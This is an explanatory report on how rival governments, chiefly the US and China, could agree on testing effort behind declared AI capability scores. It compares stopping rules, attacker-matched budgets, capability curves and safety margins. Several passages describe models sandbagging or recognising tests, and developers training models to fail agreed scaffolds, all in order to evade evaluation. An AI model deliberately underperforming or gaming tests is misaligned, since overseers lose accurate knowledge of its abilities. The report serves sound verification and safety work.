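# How Rival States Could Agree on Testing Effort Behind Declared AI Capability Scores

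## What a declared capability score is and why testing effort changes it

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, such as find security flaws in software or answer virology questions correctly. The result is usually a score, the share of test items that the model solved. Governments run these tests to learn whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon. A declared score is a score that one government reports to another about a model from its own jurisdiction, much as states report the size of their arsenals under arms control treaties. To use the score, the other government needs to know what it means, which depends largely on how hard the tester tried.

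Suppose that developers in two rival countries, A and B, have built equally capable models, and that both governments run the same 100 hacking exercises. The testers in A type each exercise into their model as a plain question and accept one answer. The model solves 15. The testers in B give their model a computer with the usual hacking tools, software that lets it work in steps and keep notes, and a large allowance of computing time. It solves 60. (The figures are invented.) Both governments declare their scores honestly, yet each would now believe that B is far ahead. If the two had agreed on special precautions for any model that scores above 50, only B would have to take them.

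An effort standard, an agreed rule on how much work testers must do before they declare a score, would address this problem. As of early December 2026, no rival governments are publicly known to have adopted one.

### What the tester can vary

In the simplest evaluations, the tester sends the model a written question (the prompt) and checks its answer against a marking scheme. This is a poor guide to many of the abilities that worry governments, because a task like breaking into a network takes more than answering one question. Testers therefore often run the model as an agent, a system that works towards a goal over many steps. The agent issues a command to a computer, receives the output, and issues the next command, continuing until it finishes or uses up its allowance. In a typical cyber exercise, the agent succeeds if it submits a secret string of characters held on a deliberately vulnerable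 computer.

Several choices by the tester affect how far the agent gets. One is the scaffold, also called a harness. A language model only produces text, and the scaffold is the software that passes its commands to the computer, returns the results and manages its memory. A poor scaffold may fill that memory with irrelevant output halfway through a long task, so that the model repeats steps it has already tried and scores lower than it would with a better scaffold.

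The tester also decides which tools the model may use, such as a command line, a Python interpreter (a program that runs Python code) or the internet. A model that must work out what a compiled program does by reasoning alone may fail, even if it could finish the task quickly with standard software.

Fine-tuning, a short round of further training on chosen examples, changes the model itself, whereas a new scaffold does not. A tester may fine-tune a model to familiarise it with a type of task, or to undo the training that makes commercial models refuse harmful requests. Undoing that training matters a great deal in tests of dangerous capabilities, because a model that refuses to answer gets no marks, even if it could have answered correctly.

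Finally, the tester decides how much inference compute to allow, meaning the computation the model may use while it works on a task. The usual limit is a token budget, which caps how many tokens (short words or parts of longer ones) the model may read and write in one attempt. A larger budget gives the model room to reason for longer and recover from false starts.

Testers can also use the computation for repeated attempts. If a model solves an exercise with probability p in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.2, the same model succeeds 20% of the time with one attempt and about 89% of the time with ten. In practice the gain is usually smaller, because a model that misreads an exercise once is likely to misread it again. The tester also needs a way to recognise the right answer among the ten,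 which is easy when the answer is a secret string and much harder when it is, say, a plan for a laboratory experiment.

### Elicitation and the elicitation gap

Elicitation is everything a tester does after training to bring out what a model can do, whether by prompting, tools, scaffolding, fine-tuning or more computation. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a post from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, lists techniques such as prompting a model to break a task into parts and having several copies of a model criticise one another's answers. The institute warns that without such techniques, testers may significantly underestimate what a model can do and what a skilled malicious user could get out of it.

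Under-elicitation is testing with too little effort, so that the score falls below what the model could reach. The elicitation gap is the size of the shortfall. S(m, e) is the score of model m under elicitation e. If a government declares S(m, e), and a stronger effort e′ would have given S(m, e′), the gap is S(m, e′) − S(m, e). In the example above, A's declaration has a gap of at least 45 exercises, because the models are equally capable and B's testers reached 60. B's declaration may also have a gap, but nobody knows how large because nobody has tried harder than B's testers did.

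This makes a score a lower bound on capability. A model that solved 60 of 100 exercises can solve at least those 60, but its failure on the other 40 shows only that it failed under this testing effort. A better scaffold next month might raise the number to 75. The lower bound assumes that the solutions did not leak into the material used to train the model or tune the scaffold. If they did, the model could reproduce answers it would never have found itself, and the score would be too high. The institute's protocol therefore includes avoiding data leakage among its standards.

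The AI Security Institute cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would have. On that estimate, a carelessly tested model could score no better than a carefully tested one trained with a fifth, or even a twentieth, of the computation. The range is broad and the measure is rough, but the effect is large enough for testing effort to reverse the apparent order of two countries' models.

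The institute describes elicitation as part science and part craft, with methods that often transfer poorly between models and tasks. A prompt or scaffold that suits one model may do little for another. Two governments could therefore follow identical instructions and still bring out much more of one model's ability than of the other's.

How much testing effort is enough also depends on whose effort the test should imitate. The institute uses elicitation to represent malicious actors who differ in technical ability, subject knowledge and access to computing power. A test that imitates a lone criminal with a modest budget may be adequate for a decision about a commercial release. A rival government has more reason to care about what a state could do with the model, and a state can hire specialists and run a task thousands of times. Negotiators would therefore have to choose among several types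 of rule for what counts as enough effort.

### Why a missile count is different

Arms control suggests a simple pattern for declarations, in which each side states a number and the other side checks it. This works for missiles because the number exists before anyone counts. Inspectors can make mistakes and governments can hide missiles, but neither changes the actual number. Two competent inspectors who see the same 400 missiles will both count 400, and greater skill will not raise the count. Negotiators can therefore set a limit of 400 without first agreeing on how skilled the inspectors must be.

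Someone has to run a test to get a model's capability score. Even an inspector with complete access to the model has no known way to work out the score from its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. The test result varies with the tester's skill, tools and budget. An honest government with an inexperienced testing team will declare too low a score without knowing it, and a dishonest one can get the same score by deliberately choosing a weak scaffold. A rival that sees only the two scores cannot tell which government was honest.

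Unlike a missile count, which changes when someone builds or scraps a missile, a model's score can also rise without any change to the model, because someone has written better software to run it. A score declared in March using the best available testing effort may be well below what the same model can do by September.

Some properties of weapons, such as a missile's range, are more like a capability score than a missile count is. Range depends on the weight the missile carries and the path it flies, so a range figure means little without the test conditions.

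A state may gain from a low score, which could keep its model below an agreed limit or conceal a lead. It may also gain from a high score, which could strengthen its position in a negotiation. In May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington could hold AI talks with Beijing because "we are in the lead" (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*), which suggests the value of appearing strong. A rule on testing effort therefore has to guard against both lax testing and inflated results.

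### Where the talks between the United States and China stand

The question is most practical for the United States and China, whose companies make the most powerful models. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that the two governments discussed an official AI dialogue when President Donald Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing in May, but did not formalise it then. On 20 September, after talks in New York with the Chinese economic official He Lifeng, Bessent announced that the dialogue had been established. He said the United States had also proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) reports him saying that Washington wanted more transparency between the two leading AI powers.

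Xi's visit to Washington later that week confirmed both arrangements. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' nearly identical texts, which describe a dialogue on risks and benefits, a next exchange in or by November, and a bilateral channel for incidents. The White House text uses "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, where the Chinese text uses "AI".

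An incident channel requires much less agreement than an exchange of scores. If an AI agent shuts down a hospital's computers, the damage is there whether or not anyone has tested the model. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that such a mechanism would require recognition of shared vulnerabilities but not strategic trust. But Paul Triolo, a Chinese technology policy specialist at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told Voice of America that each government would first need a domestic system requiring companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could accommodate.

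Bessent raised testing in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November 2026. He expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), which draws on the Treasury's release of the speech, lists two other expectations: keeping human judgment in command of the technology, and the direct channel for incidents.

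Bessent's words about exchanging practices don't commit either government to agree on scores or testing effort, adopt the other's methods, report a result, or let anyone check one. An exchange could still help prepare for such an agreement, because each side would learn what the other considers a serious test.

The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, added little on this point. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military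 AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The Chinese account of the meeting, summarised in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI.

On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but he gave no details of their content, timing or application, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The announcement is in some tension with his speech at the APEC summit, where he had opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI, while Xi called for closer coordination against its risks, as Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported. It is unclear whether officials also held the separate dialogue session due in November. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the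 G20 summit in Miami.

Exchanging testing practices may be difficult because elicitation methods improve what a model can do. A government that explains its best scaffold to a rival also helps the rival get more out of its own models. VOA reports that Trump does not want the United States to share its technological lead with China. On 8 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of copying American models by collecting their output, a charge that Beijing called groundless. The two sides will therefore probably find it easier to discuss general principles of testing than the techniques that produce the highest scores.

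## Theory: five ways to define enough effort

The hard part of writing an effort standard is deciding when testers may stop. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem from the perspective of a developer, Google DeepMind. In the paper, the goal of elicitation is to find the score a model would reach with about as much fine-tuning, prompting and inference compute as a motivated bad actor would apply. But testers can always find another way to raise a score, so they can't tell from the results when to stop.

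A cautious tester could put in more effort than an attacker probably would, counting skilled work for more than unskilled. Shah and colleagues think this is likely too conservative, and a poor use of effort if the goal is to improve safety. They leave open how much elicitation is right.

Their argument depends on there being several ways to improve a score. If tokens were the only input, testers could raise the budget until the score stopped rising. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports that for models from any one period, performance levels off past a certain number of tokens. However, a score that has leveled off under one scaffold may rise again under a better one, and nobody can list the scaffolds that engineers have yet to invent. This rules out a standard that requires testers to find a model's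 full capability, but not one that requires a defined amount of work.

Rival governments would also weigh extra testing differently from a developer. An extra month of elicitation takes Google DeepMind's staff away from other tasks. A government that receives a declaration gets a more informative number from the other side's extra month without using its own staff's time. Each government therefore has a reason to demand more testing from its rival than it would choose for itself.

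### An example with a notification threshold

Suppose that governments A and B agree to notify each other of any model that solves at least 20% of a set of hacking tasks. A has a model that solves 5% of them when testers allow 2 million tokens per task and 30% when they allow 50 million. In between, the model gains equally with each doubling of the budget. (These figures, like all the others in this example, are invented.)

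Going from 2 million to 50 million tokens takes log₂(25) ≈ 4.64 doublings, so each doubling adds 25 ÷ 4.64 ≈ 5.4 points. With a budget of b million tokens, the score in per cent is

S(b) = 5 + 5.38 × log₂(b/2).

| Token budget per task | Score | Must A notify B? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5.0% | No |
| 4 million | 10.4% | No |
| 10 million | 17.5% | No |
| 20 million | 22.9% | Yes |
| 50 million | 30.0% | Yes |

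The score reaches 20% at about 13.8 million tokens, so A has a duty to notify only if its testers allow more than that, even though the model is the same either way.

### Identical inputs

The simplest rule gives both governments the same scaffold, tools, token budget and fine-tuning budget. It is easy to write down and removes the most obvious source of misleading comparisons. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), recommends a similar rule for comparing successive generations of models, with matched budgets over a wide shared range. It also warns that even with a shared set-up, a low score may mean that the set-up failed to bring out something the model could do.

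In the example, the negotiators' choice of budget determines whether A must notify B. A government that has tested its model in private will know this, and can argue for 10 million tokens rather than 20 million on grounds of cost. The budget may also determine which side appears to be ahead. If B's model solves 15% of the tasks at 2 million tokens but only 22% at 50 million, B leads by 10 points at the small budget and A leads by 8 at the large one.

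Once the governments have fixed the settings, a developer can adapt its model to them. It could train the model to perform badly with the agreed scaffold and normally with the software its own staff use. METR (2024), an American nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, similarly warns in its guidelines that someone may have altered a model to fail particular tests while keeping the underlying ability. It gives this as one reason for active elicitation, because such tampering is harder to get away with when testers keep trying to improve the result. Under identical inputs, testers are not allowed to do this. A developer that wants a high score can also train its model to use the agreed scaffold especially well.

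A fixed list of inputs also leaves out skills that nobody has managed to write down. AISI has a checklist for its own staff but treats the more intuitive and creative parts of elicitation as evolving norms.

Giving both sides identical inputs cancels much of the advantage of having more compute or better engineers during testing, because neither side may use more than the agreed amount. The rule instead favours the side whose model suits the scaffold, which will often be the side that wrote it. Training compute also still gives an advantage. MIRI finds that models trained with more compute score higher at any inference budget, and estimates that a developer who trains with a tenth of the compute needs roughly 25 times as much inference compute to make up for it. A small shared budget would therefore make the less heavily trained model look weak, even if its owner had enough compute to close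 the gap by running it for longer.

### Best effort

Under a best-effort rule, testers choose their own methods and sign a statement that they know of no easy improvement. METR asks evaluators for such a declaration in its guidelines. The rule suits models that need different scaffolds, and testers can adopt new techniques without a change to the agreement.

If the statement is taken literally, though, A's testers could not honestly sign it at any budget in the example. After scoring 17.5% at 10 million tokens, they know they could pass 20% by changing one setting. At 50 million tokens, they can expect to gain another 5.4 points by going to 100 million, if the trend continues. A best-effort rule therefore needs a separate limit on spending. METR's accompanying protocol sets a minimum compute budget of twice the cost of the human labour needed for the task. If two governments agreed on such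 a figure as the budget, the signed statement would only have to cover the improvements that skill could bring within it.

The statement also covers only what the people signing it know, and a government can control what they know. It could keep its best scaffold inside a classified programme and assign the test to a competent team that doesn't know the scaffold exists. The team would sign in good faith, but the score would be too low. To prevent this, the governments could require a signature from someone who knows about the classified work, but that person would have the strongest reasons to say as little as possible.

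Engineering skill affects the score more under this rule than under identical inputs. Whether that helps the more skilled side depends on how the score is used. If a high score requires precautions, the side with better engineers has to take more of them, while a less skilled rival can honestly report a low score. If a high score brings bargaining power, better engineers are an advantage. Extra compute matters less, as long as the spending limit is modest.

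### A stopping rule

Negotiators could instead require testing to continue until a fixed amount of extra effort adds less than an agreed number of points to the score. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) recommends a looser version of this rule for developers who want to argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous. Evaluators should keep revising the prompts, scaffold and fine-tuning until they see no more superficial failures and returns diminish. Ideally, they should not stop while any known approach would predictably produce a large gain. They should do this work on a tuning set, kept separate from the tasks that produce the reported score, because otherwise their methods may work only on the scored tasks.

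A stopping rule accepts that the score could always go higher and lets testers stop when the gains become small. But the result depends heavily on how the governments define a step of effort. Suppose that A's testers add 2 million tokens at a time:

- If they may stop once a step adds less than 2 points, they stop at 10 million tokens and declare 17.5%.
- If they may stop only once a step adds less than 1 point, they continue to 18 million and declare 22.1%, so A must notify B.

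Now suppose each step doubles the budget. Every step adds 5.4 points, so a 6-point tolerance ends the test at 4 million tokens with a score of 10.4%. With a 5-point tolerance, the test is still running at 50 million tokens. The curve is the same in all four cases. A score that rises steadily with each doubling will seem to level off if testers add tokens in equal amounts, because each addition is a smaller fraction of the total than the last.

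AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes ongoing work to find a better stopping point, the minimum informative budget, by checking whether the hardest tasks a model can solve have stopped getting harder as compute increases. In separate work, AISI looked for the budget at which each success costs least. The cost per success falls at first, because very small budgets produce hardly any successes, and later rises, because the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. Stopping where the cost is lowest is sensible for an evaluator who has to save money, but much too early for a rival who wants to know what a government could do by spending more. In the example, if every attempt uses its full allowance, successes are cheapest at just under 3 million tokens, where the score is about 8%.

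A government that wants a low score can make the curve flatten early. McFadyen and colleagues note that an apparent plateau may come from a time limit or a cap on turns rather than from the model. A scaffold that manages the model's memory poorly can have a similar effect. If it loses the model's notes after 6 million tokens, further tokens will add little and the testers may stop.

Random variation can also lead testers to stop too early. With 100 tasks and one attempt at each, a score near 17.5% has a standard error of up to about 4 points, so testers would need many repetitions to reliably detect a 1-point gain between two separate sets of runs. AISI's *Optimal stopping* presents a tool that ends the repetitions once an estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. It requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, since a single rare success may be what testers are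 looking for. It also records the reason for each decision to stop. The tool addresses only statistical precision, so it can show that a model scores close to 17.5% with a given scaffold and budget, but not that the scaffold was good.

A stopping rule favours the side with more compute, because nobody knows in advance how long the test will last and the side with less may be unable to finish. It can also penalise good engineers, who must keep testing as long as they keep finding improvements, while a weaker team may stop sooner because it has run out of ideas.

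### Effort matched to an attacker

Another option is to ask what a particular kind of attacker could get the model to do. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the European Union's AI law, partly follows this approach. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the code requires elicitation that matches both the abilities of likely misusers and the model's expected use. Goemans and colleagues also base the effort required of testers on the attacker's sophistication.

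In the example, a lone criminal might use 2 million tokens on a task, a criminal group 10 million and an intelligence service 50 million. The scores at those budgets are 5%, 17.5% and 30%. Choosing the attacker therefore determines whether A must notify B, just as choosing the budget did. But negotiators would at least be discussing which attacker they are worried about, a question ministers can understand.

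If the governments define the attacker by money, the score will change with prices. Suppose the criminal group can spend $50 per task and a million tokens cost $5. The group can afford 10 million tokens, which gives a score of 17.5%. If the price halves, it can afford 20 million and the score rises to 22.9%, although neither the model nor the group has changed. AISI notes more generally that falling prices put large token budgets within reach of more users. A dollar limit would require regular retesting, while a token limit would represent a poorer attacker than the negotiators intended as prices fell.

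A government could lower its score by describing the attacker as less skilled than real attackers. Even an honest government would find the attacker difficult to describe. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of companies' safety policies, gave one company half marks on this point because it had listed suitable elicitation methods but had not linked them to the effort that real threat actors would make.

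The problem is worst for state attackers, who matter most to a rival. Goemans and colleagues point out that a state may have excellent private data for fine-tuning, such as an unpublished database of software vulnerabilities. Evaluators without that data will underestimate what the state could do, and a government is unlikely to reveal it just to make a test more realistic.

If the chosen attacker has modest resources, the rule helps the side with less compute and fewer specialists, because both sides can easily run the test. If the attacker is well resourced, such as an intelligence service, the rule helps the other side, because only a government with plenty of compute and skilled staff can imitate that attacker properly.

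### A declared curve

Instead of picking a single budget, each government could also declare a capability curve, which gives the model's score at every budget up to an agreed maximum. AISI recommends reporting results this way, especially if performance may still be rising when the test ends. McFadyen and colleagues explain that scores at high budgets indicate what a well-resourced actor could achieve, while scores at low budgets indicate what the model offers to people with little money.

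Under this rule, A declares scores of 5% at 2 million tokens, 17.5% at 10 million and 30% at 50 million, along with the scores at budgets in between. B can see that the model passes 20% at around 14 million tokens and is still improving at 50 million. The notification threshold must now include a budget, such as "20% at any budget up to 50 million tokens". The governments still have to agree on that budget, but they can do so using the same evidence and revise it later without repeating the tests.

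Measuring scores at several budgets takes less extra compute than it may seem, because testers can let every attempt run to the maximum budget, note when it succeeded, and then read off the scores at smaller budgets. This works if the model does not adjust its pace to the budget it is given. The maximum still has to be large, so the rule favours the side with more compute. A side with less may be able to declare only the lower part of its curve.

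A curve corrects for the choice of token budget but for little else. Bad engineering can lower every point on it. A government could also cite cost as its reason for stopping just before the budget at which its model begins to solve the hardest tasks. Two curves may differ simply because one tester spent the tokens on a single long attempt and the other on several short ones, or because only one tester told the model when an answer was wrong. The governments would have to agree on these details too, which would bring back part of the identical-inputs rule.

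Curves also reveal more than single scores. B could estimate from A's curve how much A would have to spend to use the model on a large scale. AISI finds that newer models tend to gain more from additional compute, so the side with the newest model may have the most to reveal.

### What people could extract and what the model might do unprompted

All five rules assume that a low score results from too little work. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, distinguishes two purposes of elicitation, and this assumption fits only one of them.

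Human-bounding elicitation puts an upper bound on what human adversaries could achieve by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning a model. Testers stand in for the adversaries, and their best result serves as the bound if they are more capable than the people they represent. The post's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably outmatch all the likely lone terrorists combined but not the worldwide community of open-source developers.

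A score is only a lower bound on what the model can do, but it can also be an upper bound on what people less well equipped than the testers could do with it. If A's testers score 17.5% and are better equipped than any criminal group, no such group should score more than about 17.5% with the model on similar tasks.

This reasoning fails when the adversary is a state. B's main concern may be what A's own intelligence services could do with the model, and no other testers are sure to be as capable as those services. To give B an upper bound, A would have to assign its best offensive hackers to the test and let them use everything they have. A would have strong reasons to refuse, even if it didn't intend to cheat.

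Generalization-bounding elicitation concerns the model's own behaviour. A model may act harmlessly in tests but dangerously on different inputs in real use. It may also sandbag, or deliberately underperform on the test. A larger token budget does not prevent this, because a model that sandbags at 2 million tokens can also do so at 50 million.

Suppose A's model recognises the hacking tasks as a test and never solves more than 5% of them. Under the stopping rule, A's testers add 2 million tokens, see no gain and stop. They declare 5% without breaking any rule. Their best-effort statement would be sincere, and the curve they declared would be flat.

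Testers have two main ways to deal with this. They can prompt a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training, or they can fine-tune the model on the dangerous skill itself, so that training penalises any holding back. Fine-tuning works only if the model holds back on the tuning tasks as well as the evaluation tasks, the training detects the poor performance, and the penalty removes it. If a developer splits ten dangerous tasks evenly between tuning and evaluation, training might never penalise a model that holds back on only one of the evaluation tasks.

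The two purposes need different declarations. For a limit on human adversaries, A would report its score with a description of its testers, including their number, skills, working time and budget. B could then judge which adversaries those testers could plausibly represent. For a claim about the model's own behaviour, B would need evidence that the model had not held back, such as its scores before and after fine-tuning on similar tasks. Goemans and colleagues consider sandbagging less relevant when the only concern is misuse by people. An agreement covering both dangers would need both kinds of evidence, and governments could reasonably begin with the simpler one.

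### Replacing some effort with a safety margin

Governments could accept a limited test and add a safety margin to the score to allow for capabilities the testers failed to bring out. Under METR's protocol, evaluators adjust the measured score for further elicitation and other likely improvements before comparing it with a threshold. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains that the European code has developers quantify a safety margin that accounts for gaps in their evaluations.

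Lowering the threshold has the same effect as raising the score. Goemans and colleagues suggest conservative thresholds as protection against elicitation techniques that others keep secret. Developers also measure buffers in time or training computation instead of points. Shah and colleagues describe setting the alarm a certain number of months, or a certain amount of computation, before the dangerous level.

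In the example, A could test at 10 million tokens, add 5 points to its score of 17.5% and notify B. This would spare it from paying for runs of up to 50 million tokens, but the right margin is hard to choose. METR (2024) measured how much later work had improved GPT-4, a model now several generations old, on a set of moderately easy tasks. OpenAI's own training after the initial stage had added 26 points. METR's improvements to the prompts, tools and use of inference compute added another 8, a gain that was not statistically significant. This suggests that a small margin may be enough once a developer has competently trained a model to act as an agent. But even 8 points would be too small in the example, where moving from 10 million to 50 million tokens adds 12.5.

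A fixed margin also rewards weak testing. With a 10-point margin, A would declare 15% after testing at 2 million tokens and would not have to notify B. After a more careful test at 10 million tokens, it would declare 27.5% and would have to notify B.

The margin should therefore shrink as testers do more testing. If the governments set 50 million tokens as their standard, A could add 5.4 points to its score for each doubling needed to get from its test's token count to that standard. A would add 25 points after a test of 2 million tokens and 12.5 after one of 10 million. The adjusted score is 30% in both cases, so A gains nothing by stopping early.

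This works because the example assumes a known gain per doubling. In practice the gain varies between models and tasks, and A would measure it itself. B would probably insist on a higher figure from other models, and A could call that figure arbitrary.

A government with an excellent testing team could reasonably object to any standard margin, since it may already have found most of the improvement that testing can reveal. A government with little compute would object to a margin that shrinks as testing effort increases, because it would face restrictions for not running tests it lacks the compute for. Officials on either side might refuse to accept duties based on capability that nobody has observed.

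A government that wants to look strong, however, might welcome a generous margin. The two sides could reduce this temptation by declaring the measured score and the margin separately, and using the sum only to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. They would still have no good way to set a margin for sandbagging, because a model that deliberately fails could be hiding a few points or nearly all of its ability.

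## Written protocols: what evaluators and governments already require

Evaluators and regulators have already written a good deal about elicitation. They wrote it for their own staff, companies and allied institutes, so none of it deals with a government that distrusts another's score. It is also much more specific about the kinds of work testers should do than about how much. The few amounts it gives are in different units, including causes of failure, working days, shares of test items and money.

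### Sorting failures by how easy they are to fix

METR's 2024 guidelines, designed mainly for tests of autonomous agents, come closest to specifying when testers may stop. METR wanted a score that shows what a model could do after a plausible amount of further improvement, without requiring testers to make all those improvements first. Testers therefore do some basic work on the model, look at how it still fails, and treat each failure according to how easily someone could fix it.

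The basic work includes enough fine-tuning for the model to follow instructions, use tools and act as an agent. Testers also give it the best scaffold available, which must at least let it reason step by step, use a command line and cope with tasks too long for its memory. If they have several versions of the model or scaffold, they use the one that scores highest. The model should not be noticeably worse at these basics than earlier generations were.

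METR then divides the remaining failures into three kinds:

- A spurious failure has little to do with the model's ability, and a small fix would remove it on almost any task. Examples are a refusal on ethical grounds and faulty software that cuts off part of the instructions.
- A real failure has no obvious fix. The model may reason wrongly about a difficult technical concept, for example, or struggle to use information from earlier in the task.
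- A tradeoff has an easy fix that may cause trouble elsewhere. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, but telling it to check less could lead to mistakes on other tasks.

Testers first try to remove failures on a tuning set and then run the model on the evaluation set. If a spurious failure appears in that run, they must repair it and repeat the attempt, repair it and continue from the same point, or count the attempt as a success. Real failures count as failures, provided the testers made a good-faith effort to fix that kind of failure during tuning. Testers may treat failures that involve tradeoffs as either spurious or real.

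The choice of repair can change the score. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a task, succeeds in 40, refuses in 10, and tries and fails in 50. If the testers count the refusals as successes, they report 50%. If they discard the refusals and repeat those 10 attempts, the model will probably succeed in about four of them, since it succeeded in 40 of the 90 attempts it didn't refuse, and they report about 44%. The guidelines allow both methods. Counting refusals as successes is cautious when a high score brings extra precautions, but it also lets a government that wants to look strong easily add about 6 points to its score.

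Testers may stop tuning once they have dealt with all spurious failures and addressed every major type of failure. Because new types can keep appearing, METR also lets them stop after addressing the top five causes of failure, if fixing those only reveals new ones.

Two governments could write this limit on effort into an agreement, but they would need a shared list of causes, because the amount of work required depends on how testers divide them. Suppose a model has 60 failures left, 30 from poor memory and 30 spread evenly over six other causes. A team that records poor memory as one cause must address it and four others, which together account for 50 failures. Another team records the memory failures under five headings, such as lost passwords and forgotten file names, with six failures each. Its top five causes are then all memory problems, so it can stop after addressing only 30 failures.

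METR can also count the cause of a real failure as addressed if testers tried to fix it and did not succeed. It sets no minimum number of hours or experiments for the attempt, so a team with weak engineers could meet the rule after a short, honest effort.

METR adds several checks on the result. Testers may exclude or repeat runs that went wrong for spurious reasons, but if doing so lowers the score significantly, METR treats this as evidence of gaming. A low success rate on easy tasks may mean the elicitation was poor. A much higher score on the tuning set than on the evaluation set may mean the testers fitted their methods too closely to the tuning tasks. METR also asks testers to run the whole procedure on a reference model, such as GPT-4, to see whether it gives a reasonable score.

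At the end, the testers make the best-effort declaration described earlier and also declare that any safety margin they added is large enough. The best-effort declaration means that they do not expect another team to do significantly better. METR suggests checking this later by having another team try. This makes the declaration more useful to a rival than a bare promise of best effort, because it can be proved wrong. However, the other team would need access to the model, which is what a government is least likely to give.

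METR said it had not yet carried out a full evaluation by this method or confirmed by experiment that the three kinds of failure behave as it expected. It described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

### Keeping the practice tasks apart from the score

Government institutes have concentrated on running elicitation as a proper experiment. Under the AI Security Institute's checklist, staff establish a baseline, choose a type of analysis and run a pilot study before the main work. They record both the techniques that helped and those that failed, so that colleagues do not repeat the failed ones. They also look for glaring failures, check that the model is using its tools properly, and try to cover all the prompting techniques that might raise its score.

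In its published summary, the institute doesn't give a number of prompts, hours or tokens. Its only indication of quantity is the word "exhaust", which taken literally sets no stopping point, since testers can always write another prompt.

The American counterpart is NIST AI 800-2, a document on automated benchmark tests from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public draft in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models, wrote the document mainly for technical staff, and following it is voluntary. It covers choosing a test, running it and reporting the results. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) asked NIST to cover certification too, because regulators and insurers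 increasingly rely on test results. A government that receives a rival's score similarly relies on test results. NIST does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026.

*Best Practice*, a July 2026 document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on this draft. The network is a group of government institutes, and its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The document is therefore the closest thing to an agreement between governments on how to elicit a model's abilities, though it is written for independent evaluators, not the governments themselves.

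China is not a member of the Network, and the United States has given it a political purpose that would make it hard for China to join. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes CAISI's participation as a way to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The Network's guidance is public, and a Chinese institute could follow most of it without joining. Negotiators might find it easier to borrow the methods under a different name.

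The Network's most concrete instruction concerns the test items. Testers should divide them into three groups with no items in common:

- An exploratory set of perhaps two to five items, which testers use to try things by hand and see how the model behaves.
- A tuning set, typically 70–80% of the items, for improving prompts and settings.
- An evaluation set, typically 20–30% of the items, which testers do not look at until the tuning is over and use only for the reported score.

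The Network calls neglecting this separation one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. But the split leaves few items for scoring. Of 100 items, the evaluation set might contain 25. A model that solves 17.5% of such tasks on average, with one attempt at each of the 25, has about a 45% chance of solving at least five, for a score of 20% or more. Under the notification threshold in the earlier example, whether the government had to notify its rival would depend largely on chance.

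The Network describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the sets usually matters more. With 2,000 items, testers could tune on a few hundred and keep the rest for the score. The Network also recommends running each item several times and calculating beforehand how many items are needed to detect a difference of a given size. Repeated attempts reduce the effect of luck on each item's score, but they cannot correct for an evaluation set that happens to contain unusually hard items.

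Rival governments would also have to agree on who divides the items. The Network lets evaluators split the items themselves as long as they document the split and explain their reasons. A government that wanted a low score could put the hardest items in the evaluation set and write a plausible explanation. Drawing the items at random, by a method the other side can repeat, would prevent this.

### What testers may vary, and what they must write down

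The Network separates how testers score a model's answers from how they get the model to produce them. Testers should always use the same scoring criteria and graders for every model in a comparison, but prompts and other generation settings can differ. If the aim is to find out what each model can do, testers may give each one the prompt that suits it, because a bad prompt reveals little about a model's ability.

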